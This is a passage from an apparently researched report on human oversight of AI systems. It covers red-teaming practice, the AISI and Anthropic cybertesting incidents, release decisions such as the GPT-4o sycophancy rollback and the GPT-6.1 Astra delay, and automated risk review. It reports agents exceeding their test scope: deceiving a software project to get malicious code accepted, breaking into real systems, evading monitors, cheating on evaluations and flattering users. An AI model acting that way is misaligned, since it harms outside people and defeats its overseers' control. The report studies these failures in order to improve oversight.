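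Overseers may also need skills that people doing the work don't. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) lists breaking a task into parts, prompting, reviewing, and judging when not to delegate. One reason, which Bainbridge gave in 1983, is that when a computer is installed because it decides better and faster than people, no operator can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge at a higher level whether the results are acceptable.

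But the newer skills seem to build on the older ones. In a study by Balepur and colleagues, prior programming knowledge helped students understand an agent's code, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are better at deciding when to trust AI with it. Nobody seems to have tested whether a person trained only to review could catch as many errors as someone who had first spent years doing the work.

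### Unaided work, simulators and rotation

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Similarly, doctors at the colonoscopy centres in Poland and Japan regularly worked without AI. Unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. If the Polish decline was real, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. But neither study included doctors who always had AI, so the decline might have been worse without the unaided days.

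People may not follow such a schedule, either. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, despite explicit warnings. An organization that wants unaided practice will probably have to enforce it technically by switching the tool off, as the Polish centres did automatically.

Practice also takes time from review. Suppose each of the ten reviewers in the earlier invented example spends one day in five on unaided work. Under setting A, the time for each alert falls from 7.0 to 5.6 minutes, and the team stops 13.5 harms a day instead of 14.4. The practice is worthwhile only if reviewers would become at least 25% slower at recognizing harm without it. A team could measure any slowdown by tracking how quickly reviewers recognize seeded cases.

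Bainbridge reports that simple pictures were enough to teach industrial operators some kinds of fault, but that they needed a moving simulation to learn faults that show up as changes over time. Learning to recognize known faults did not prepare them for unknown ones. Since trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, she recommended teaching general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. An oversight team could do this with recorded agent sessions. Unlike a seeded case in a live queue, a simulation lets people practise the whole response, including stopping the agent and limiting the damage.

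A reviewer also needs time to find out what an agent is doing right now, which practice and simulation can't teach. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive. Unlike an aircraft in flight, many agents can stop. If a monitor that raises an alert also pauses the agent, the reviewer can read the log before deciding, instead of catching up while the agent carries on.

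Rotation between doing and overseeing has the least evidence. The Durham researchers studied rotation among miners, but not whether it preserved skills. A trial could randomly assign some reviewers to spend part of each month on the work that agents do, and compare how many seeded errors each group catches a year later. The reviewers who rotate would have to review other teams' agents to avoid a conflict of interest.

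### Where experienced overseers will come from

All these measures assume that a team already has skilled people. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that if AI does all the basic vulnerability scans, alert sorting and log analysis, the security industry will lose the work that trains its future experts. Oversight teams are creating the same problem in their own monitoring, where automated layers now handle the easy alerts and pass on the difficult ones. This uses experts' time well but leaves beginners with no work they are ready to do.

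The shortage would take years to show. In a hypothetical company with 20 senior reviewers, a tenth leave each year, and enough juniors qualify after five years of training to replace them. If the company stops hiring juniors, nothing seems wrong for five years, because those already in training keep replacing the seniors who leave. If it notices the shortage two years after that and starts hiring again, the new juniors won't qualify for another five years. By then, fewer than ten of the 20 senior posts will be filled.

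*Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes designing coding agents so that people learn as they work. An oversight team could also keep some easy cases for beginners by giving them a random sample of the alerts that software has already closed. The team would hide the software's decisions until the beginners had made their own, and a senior reviewer would discuss any disagreements with them. The team could also use the sample to estimate how often the software closes an alert it shouldn't. Engineers would have to build this into the queue, and managers would have to pay for reviews that seem unnecessary because the software has already closed the alerts. The company also risks losing the reviewers it trains to competitors that do no training themselves.

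## Red-teaming: people, automated testing and test environments

A red team searches for harms, ideally before users encounter them, whereas monitoring and approval deal with whatever an AI system does. The team decides which harms to look for, so it can miss an entire kind that no member thought of. Red-teaming can also distress the testers, and a system under test may harm people outside the test.

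### From choosing harms to retesting

Microsoft has published a detailed account of its procedure. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draw on more than 80 exercises that the company's red team ran between 2021 and October 2024. Suppose a team like theirs tests software that summarizes patient records for doctors. The exercise might run as follows:

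1. The team chooses the harms. It starts from something that could happen to a real person, such as a doctor prescribing the wrong drug because a summary left out an allergy. The list depends on where a company uses the model, so the same model in a creative-writing tool would need a different one.
2. The team works backwards from each harm to the ways it could come about, and decides whose behaviour to imitate. This could be a criminal, but it could also be a hurried doctor who asks a vague question.
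3. Testers try these routes on the whole product, including its databases and filters, because a test of the model alone can miss weaknesses in the way the parts fit together.
4. They judge each output. A missing allergy counts as a failure, while a clumsy sentence doesn't.
5. They report the steps that led to the failure, the weakness behind it and its likely impact. At Microsoft, product teams then develop the fix.
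6. Testers repeat the steps on the corrected product. They also check that the fix hasn't made the summaries useless.

Red-teaming overlaps with safety evaluation, in which testers give a model prepared inputs and score whether it did the right thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. Those tests cover only the harms their builders had in mind. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the red team's job is to explore unfamiliar harms and then help build tests for them. For instance, when models became more persuasive, the team examined whether criminals could use one to automate scams.

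A red team may find nothing because the system is safe or because the team looked in the wrong places. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed industry cases and research and found important questions about what "red-teaming" means. They consider it valuable but warn that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

### What automation does to the job

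Microsoft's team gave up on fully manual testing because the company was building far more AI products and each of them could do more. It developed PyRIT, an open-source tool for automating parts of an exercise, and Bullwinkel and colleagues credit it with finding serious weaknesses faster and covering more risks. The work now divides roughly like this:

| Step | Automated tools | People |
|---|---|---|
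| Choosing harms | Supply lists of known harms | Anticipate new harms and set priorities |
| Testing | Produce and run many variations | Try unfamiliar situations, using expert or personal knowledge |
| Judging | Score outputs and pick out suspicious ones | Settle doubtful cases and check the scoring |
| Reporting | Organize the records | Explain the weakness and its severity |
| Retesting | Repeat earlier attempts | Decide whether the fix is good enough |

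In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated method for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended systems. This suggests that tools can now do some of the inventive work of red-teaming too. In July AISI published early lessons from red-teaming the monitors that AI companies use internally.

More attempts mean more outputs to judge. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, AISI's testing of 22 models involved 1.8 million attempts and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Judging every attempt at one minute each would take one person 30,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work.

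Suppose instead that software made the first judgement, caught every harmful output and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. People would then have to sort about 87,000 false alarms from the 62,000 real cases, which would take roughly 2,500 hours at the same speed. A tool that produces attempts is therefore more useful to a team that can also judge the results, just as a sensitive monitor is more useful to a large team. Unlike people who review live alerts, red-teamers can judge a random sample and ignore the rest if they only want to know how common a known weakness is.

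Automation may also narrow a team's idea of harm. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, compare red-teaming with the early years of content moderation on social media. Platforms first relied on their own employees' intuitions, summed up in the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". Those employees didn't represent the platforms' full range of users, and they often underestimated harms to women and minorities. Early AI red teams likewise had to make up their own lists of harms. If engineers build an automated judge from such a list, it will repeat the list's gaps across a very large number of outputs.

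The essay presents this history as a warning, but nobody seems to have measured whether automated red teams find fewer kinds of harm. They could find more if testers spend the time they save on unfamiliar situations. Managers have some control over this, because testers who are rewarded for the number of attempts or successes have an incentive to keep running the tool on harms it already covers.

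### Employees, experts, contractors and volunteers

Who does the testing affects what a team finds and how well it treats its members. Gillespie and colleagues describe several arrangements. Company employees usually have secure jobs and understand the technology, but they may not be free to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI also asked more than 50 outside experts to help test it. Most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Companies often reward such experts with prestige, free use of their models or job opportunities instead of money.

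Other companies hire contractors, often overseas, through firms that supply data workers. In an early project, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained online workers, told them to "make the AI behave badly", and had them judge the responses. At the DEFCON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tested large language models. The organizers had removed enough technical barriers that novices and even children could take part. Some companies also pay outsiders for each weakness they report, so testers aren't paid for hours in which they find nothing.

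Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Their average age was 26, more than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women. The researchers found that companies marginalized vulnerable testers and noticed subtle risks to vulnerable users only after release. They trace these problems largely to organizational resistance and inertia, and recommend research with users and red-teaming throughout development. Seventeen interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but a faster testing tool probably wouldn't solve them.

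Ren and colleagues cite research by Dominique and others in which ready-made templates improved the performance of people without red-teaming expertise. A company that relies on volunteers might therefore gain more from templates than one with a veteran team, but confirming this would require comparing the two groups.

### Distress and protection

Unlike content moderators, who look at disturbing material that somebody else made, red-teamers often have to help make it, for example by playing a violent extremist in conversation with a model. They then document the result and start again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this work "interactional labor" and argues that it can harm people in ways that watching doesn't.

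Direct evidence on how the work affects red-teamers is limited and mixed. Pendse and colleagues cite research by Zhang and others in which red-teamers described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. But Anthropic measured its own red-teamers' well-being and found that they felt positive about the tasks. Both accounts may be accurate, since people, topics and working conditions differ, but employers can't use either to estimate what share of testers will be harmed.

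Knowing that a model isn't a person may not fully protect a tester from stress. Mel Slater and others repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in virtual reality, asking people to give electric shocks to a learner they knew was simulated. The participants still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when the learner communicated only by text. This is better evidence than Pendse and colleagues' other comparison, with soldiers who had killed people in war, but a stressful laboratory session doesn't show that red-teaming causes lasting harm.

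In a survey of 188 content moderators cited by Pendse and colleagues, those who saw distressing material more often were also more distressed. Pendse and colleagues write that "only 93.1%" had moderate to severe distress, but the odd wording may be a slip, so the figure is unsafe to rely on. The survey can't prove that the material caused the distress, but it gives managers a reason to limit how much each person sees.

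Researchers have tested ways of altering images to protect content moderators. Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishan reported in 2019 that showing images in greyscale reduced the emotional impact on reviewers in a real review operation, while fully blurred images were difficult to review. In 2020 Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease found that online workers who could selectively reveal parts of a blurred image were less affected and remained fast and accurate. Neither method does much to protect a red-teamer who has to write a disturbing conversation.

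Pendse and colleagues look to other professions for habits that could protect red-teamers. Actors also play malicious people, therapists have to come to terms with their part in possible harm, and conflict photographers document it. The comparisons are sensible, but the case for borrowing these professions' protections rests on analogy, not on trials with red-teamers. In describing its external red-teaming, OpenAI recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. But support that comes as an employee benefit won't reach contractors, who may need it just as much.

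Automation could change which protections are useful. If software writes the extremist's prompts, the tester only reviews the results, much as a content moderator does. Blurring images or showing them in greyscale could then help. But the tester may also see far more material in a day, and worse material if the software filters out the mild cases. Whether the tool makes the job easier or harder to bear may depend on how many outputs a manager expects each person to review.

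### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 a test by AISI went wrong and exposed weaknesses in the testing team's own arrangements. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had to solve security challenges on simulated computer networks. The team compared an existing network with a new one and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents worked in isolated virtual machines, but AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable attacker would have.

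In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organizations outside the test, most seriously by using deception to try to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no resulting harm. Almost all of them came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Together with a figure from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the report gives this breakdown:

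| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI disabled all users' access to the models later that day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

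The response was fast, but the alert came late. The unsanctioned activity had begun on Saturday, July 25, and AISI wasn't alerted until a Tuesday. No monitor was watching the evaluation as it ran, so AISI's general security monitoring picked up the traffic. The test measured whether agents could solve the challenge, so its most important finding, the unsanctioned activity, came from outside the evaluation. AISI points out that it exists to uncover such behaviour, but outsiders had to deal with it first. A human reviewer at a volunteer project rejected the malicious code, and AISI concedes that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

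Several other arrangements contributed to the misbehavior. The agents needed internet access to download tools, but the open connection let them do much more. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without exceeding the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so correcting the descriptions wouldn't have been enough to prevent the problem.

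AISI had allowed open access based on a judgement about risk, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning in April, when it reported that an agent in one of its isolated environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was. On July 21, four days before the unsanctioned activity began, it also reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A clean record with earlier models was weak reassurance. Even the 44 clean runs in this exercise are compatible with a true rate of unsanctioned activity of up to about 7%.

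Restricting access and monitoring agents could partly substitute for each other, like the brakes and the operator in Uber's test car. Open access would have been easier to justify with a live monitor that could block actions, and after-the-fact monitoring might have been enough if agents could reach only a few approved sites. AISI combined the most permissive access with monitoring designed for another purpose, though a team reviewing either decision alone could have found it reasonable.

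### Remedies and later reviews

The remedies AISI announced fall on both sides:

| Problem | Technical remedy | Organizational remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | Fine-grained network controls | Staff must justify access instead of granting it by default |
| Late detection | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions | An audit of past evaluations for missed cases |
| Reliance on the model's restraint | Limits on what an agent can reach or do | Evaluation designs that assume a model may exceed its remit |

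AISI also added checks that each task is correctly specified and that agents can solve it by the intended route. On October 1, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, made the promised changes with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. AISI had also worked on how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations.

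Work arrangements will need to match what the new monitor does. If it blocks actions automatically, it can protect people on a Saturday night with no one on duty, but if it only flags them, someone must be awake and have the authority to stop the run. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their test environments after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not improved as quickly.

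Later research gives a reason not to rely on better instructions alone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. In its accompanying summary, AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

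AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model, so neither is an independent judge of what went wrong. AISI said in August that it planned to have METR, an independent research organization, review the incident, but no review appears to have come out by early December. The scope of any review will matter. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face from a test environment in July, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two organizations to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. But CyberScoop, citing OpenAI's own report, says the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months before it.

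METR has wider access for its investigation of four incidents at Anthropic, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and staff who are allowed to share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in tests built by one outside partner. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, and they broke into real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the affected organizations hadn't noticed until Anthropic contacted them, so a testing team can't count on outsiders to report a break-in.

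Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests that it believed might have had internet access. It missed the fourth because its transcript wasn't among them, and discovered the gap only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then used software to search about 481 million transcripts and had Claude look more closely at the 9.2 million that the software selected. It found no further incidents of similar severity. Anthropic needed a reliable record of which tests could reach the internet to catch the fourth incident the first time, since a more accurate scanner would still not have been given that transcript.

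## Deciding whether an AI system may be released

Red teams and monitors can find a dangerous weakness in an AI system, but other people decide whether the company still releases it. They weigh the test results against the benefits of releasing the system and the drawbacks of waiting. Their decision can go wrong because nobody ran the right test, or because the people who noticed a problem had no power to stop the release.

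### Who recommends, who decides and who can block

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tests whether a model could cause such harm and whether its safeguards are strong enough. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can recommend a release, further tests or stronger protections, but it cannot block a release. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI said in 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees those leaders, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

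OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it after its Astra models neared the highest level of cyber capability.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) also describes earlier checks. A model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and then to the public. Before each move, OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Employee use is already risky, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, looks again at alerts from internal use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions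 at any stage, which suggests that it doesn't examine all of them.

Other laboratories give the decision to different people. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together, based on a written report about the model's capabilities. They had to share their decision, the report and any internal objections with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic revised the policy in 2026. Once a model reached a critical level of capability, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a safety case, a written argument that the risks were acceptable. An internal governance body had to find the argument adequate before general release.

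METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability arrangements and conditions for halting development among the features these policies share. But the people who decide whether to release a system work for the company that would profit from the release.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, not only flattering them but also encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew when it decided to release the update.

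| Check before release | Result | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | Favoured release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Favoured release and prevailed |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | Raised doubts that OpenAI overruled |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process | None |

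The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault, because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because training and evaluation both relied partly on users' approval, a fault that raises approval can get through both.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Optimizing the parts separately seems to have failed here even though all of them were technical.

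By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### A missing test and a missing right to block

OpenAI's account describes two independent faults. The company had no sycophancy test in its release process, so nobody could check the testers' unease against a measurement. The testers also had no authority to delay the release until someone had investigated.

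Adding a sycophancy test would not have fixed the second fault, because OpenAI used its existing tests for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. If it had treated a sycophancy test the same way, it could have weighed a bad score against user satisfaction. Even with a right to block the launch, the testers would still have needed to know what to look for. They had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but some of them were more worried about this update's tone and style.

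An invented example shows why the two repairs belong together. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, and five have a harmful fault that its standard tests miss. Expert testers feel uneasy about four of those five and about 19 of the 95 good ones. The company can build a targeted test for whatever worries them, and 90% of harmful updates and 10% of good ones would fail it.

| What the testers may do | Harmful updates stopped | Good updates stopped |
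|---|---|---|
| Advise only | 0 | 0 |
| Cancel a release | 4 | 19 |
| Pause a release until a targeted test is done | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The right to pause a release works well only with engineers who can quickly turn a vague worry into a measurement. Testers who can cancel releases without such a targeted test stop almost five good updates for every harmful one, and managers will probably take the power away. If testers can only advise, and managers go by the standard tests, the ability to build a targeted test goes unused.

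If the company already knows about a fault, a standard test that the system must pass before release is enough, and the testers' unease adds little. The testers' authority matters most for faults that nobody has thought to measure.

OpenAI changed both its technical safeguards and how it organizes release decisions. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches because of qualitative signals even when user trials look good, and planned an extra phase in which volunteers would try some models before release. But this commitment is made by the company as a whole and doesn't give any particular tester the right to insist on a pause.

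The episode is also weak evidence about how good the testers' judgement usually is. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year, and OpenAI didn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out fine. Without that figure, a company can't tell whether giving testers a veto would block one good release a year or most of them.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

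By contrast, in September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that researchers had raised the concerns. Ray reported the model's deception and its failure to check back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behaviour.

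These statements explain what was wrong with the model but not how the process stopped it. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether the model failed a threshold the company had set beforehand, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether the board's committee intervened. It is also unclear whether anyone argued for release. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a standard, but it can also describe an overall judgement.

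The previous release, GPT-6 Astra, suggests that OpenAI does not use a single pass mark to decide whether to release a model. The company had introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before employees may use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reported that the model respected limits better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, with more monitoring, so at least one measure could get worse without stopping a launch.

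Outsiders also disagreed about what the good scores meant. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% on a test that tempted models to cheat, but Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, did not find such sudden falls encouraging, according to Transformer. A model can learn to behave well on tests that resemble its training without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere, so a release decision based mainly on those tests would be unreliable.

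The reforms of 2025 may well have contributed to OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1, since deception was one of the problems that the company had promised to treat as a reason to block a release. Other events could also explain the decision. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent reached the internet from its training environment. AI executives were due at the White House the day after the decision to discuss safety. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before, so it had less to lose by waiting than a company with nothing new to sell.

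The decision also did not test the hardest part of the reforms. In 2025 the testers' unease conflicted with favourable numbers, whereas in 2026 the researchers' concerns and the signs of deception seem to have supported the same conclusion. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether a feeling that something is "slightly off" would now outweigh good scores and happy users.

The September pause shows a different limit on authority. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor detected the agent's connection within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This shortens only the time between the instruction and the stop, so it would have made little difference in September if people spent most of those hours deciding what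 to do.

### Months, weeks or days of testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The same month, OpenAI announced a growing set of automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, and said experts would still do "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things.

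Automation can save testers a lot of time. If a model shows no failures in 3,000 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate in such trials is below 0.1%. At ten minutes per trial, 12 people would need slightly more than a working week to run these trials, while software could finish in an afternoon.

Other kinds of testing can't go much faster. Experts need time to develop and investigate vague suspicions, and some failures appear only in long tasks. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents, and wrote in its account of the model that tests should match the length of real tasks. If an agent works for three days at a time, testers with one week can run many copies at once, but they have time for only one round of finding a fault, fixing it and repeating the test.

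OpenAI has slowed down several times since then. It paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and in August it kept many workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. In November it said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. These pauses are better evidence of caution than a promise to be careful, but they mostly gave OpenAI time to secure training. We can't tell from them how many days testers had with each finished model.

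### The case for releasing quickly

A safety review can easily overlook the harm caused by a slow release. If the new model is safer than the one already in use, every week of delay prolongs the harm that the old one does. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. A reviewer who compared Astra only with an ideal model might have kept the worse model in service.

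Developers also learn things from use that they miss in tests. OpenAI turned failures from internal use of its long-running model into new tests, and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in practice. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this view, since two days of public use revealed what the whole review had missed. But users bore the risk, and some of them may have acted on bad advice before the rollback.

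OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But competition also puts pressure on laboratories not to wait. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes the company's reasoning that a laboratory that waits alone may lose ground to a less careful one. OpenAI therefore proposes thresholds for every laboratory, starting with how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the exact threshold.

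The same reasoning can weaken a company's own rules. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that clause. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Even so, a reviewer who argues for delay may have to show both that the model is dangerous and that no competitor is about to release something worse.

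How quickly a company should release an AI system depends largely on whether it can undo the harm the system might cause. If a chatbot turns out to flatter its users, the company can withdraw it within a day, so a small trial that it can end quickly may protect people better than another month of laboratory tests. But the company can't undo an attack on a hospital's network, so for harms of that kind, the power to block a release matters much more than the power to withdraw the system afterwards.

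### Reviewers who don't answer to the product team

A reviewer's right to block a release is of little use if exercising it damages their career. Company leaders hear from the Safety Advisory Group, but they are also responsible for revenue and launch dates. A board committee is less involved in the product, but it depends on the company's staff for information.

OpenAI began a trial of a more independent arrangement in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication. Assessors who can publish their findings can embarrass a company that ignores them, but publishing doesn't give them a vote on the release. They also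 need enough time with the final model, because otherwise their independent assessment will apply only to an earlier version.

### Automated risk review at Meta

Meta has gone furthest towards letting software make the decision. In May 2025 NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of new features' risks to privacy and society. Previously, human assessors had to approve a feature before launch. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision that lists the risks and requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements.

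Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025, news outlets reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organization as automated checks replaced manual review.

There is a good case for automating such a gate. Most changes to an app are minor, and a person who approves hundreds of them is likely to stop reading carefully, as users of coding agents did with permission prompts. Anthropic's automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Software also applies the same rule regardless of the day or time.

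But Anthropic's classifier examined the command the agent was about to run, while Meta's system depends on what a product team writes about its own feature. A team that hasn't noticed a risk can't report it, and a team with a deadline has a reason to describe its feature as routine. A more accurate model wouldn't fix this problem. Meta could ask reviewers to inspect the actual feature in a random sample of automatic approvals, and publish how often they disagree with the approval. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the new review process misses more risks than the old one.

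The benefit also depends on staffing. If software takes over 90% of the reviews and the company keeps all its reviewers, they can give each remaining case ten times as much attention. If the company also cuts 90% of its reviewers, the difficult cases get no more attention than before, and the company only saves money.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person harms them and protects the technology's reputation.

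The Uber crash in Tempe fits much of this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She could have watched the road, but it was Uber that had switched off the factory brakes, delayed the software's own braking and removed the second person from the car.

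The idea doesn't fit OpenAI's expert testers well. They had little control over the GPT-4o decision, but they didn't take the blame for it. The company wrote that it had made the wrong call and should have paid closer attention to them. The idea also doesn't fit executives who see the evidence and can refuse a release, because they control the decisions they would be blamed for.

It fits better where a company asks someone to sign off on a system that they can't properly examine, and could cite the signature in its defense after a scandal. A tester who certifies a model after three days with an earlier version is in this position. So is a product manager at Meta who confirms that a feature meets requirements written by software, if the software missed a risk that only a specialist would have recognized.

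The person who signs the release form should see the full results for the version that will go out, have enough time to question them, and be able to postpone the launch without asking the team that wants it. If the company won't grant those powers, the executive who has them should sign. Taking the name off the form instead would make matters worse, because nobody would then have a personal reason to object.

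## A procedure for designing an oversight team's tools and jobs

A person can refuse to sign a release form only if someone has arranged the tests, the time and the authority beforehand. Everyday monitoring needs the same preparation. Researchers who study socio-technical systems have written general principles for this preparation, which an oversight team can turn into six steps.

### Principles from Cherns and Clegg

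Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, condensed the tradition's experience into nine principles in 1976. Mumford, in *Socio-Technical Design*, lists them. Cherns revised them in 1987, and 森田 (2007), in *ソシオ・テクニカル・デザインの原則の展開と今日的意義*, gives a version that also covers power and authority. In 2000 the organizational psychologist Chris Clegg published 19 principles, which McKay, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Socio-Technical Systems*, apply to an invented pizza restaurant. Five ideas from these lists matter most for oversight:

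- Specify no more than necessary. Designers fix what is essential and leave the rest to the people who do the work. Reviewers must stop an agent that leaks private data, but they can decide among themselves how to share the queue.
- Control errors near their source. In McKay and colleagues' restaurant, cooks with raw ingredients can make more salads if the pizza oven fails. Cooks who only reheat ready-made pizzas can't.
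- Send information first to the people who can act on it. Cherns wanted figures about a group's efficiency to reach the group before its managers.
- Match authority to responsibility. Someone whose job is to stop a harmful agent needs a working switch and permission to use it.
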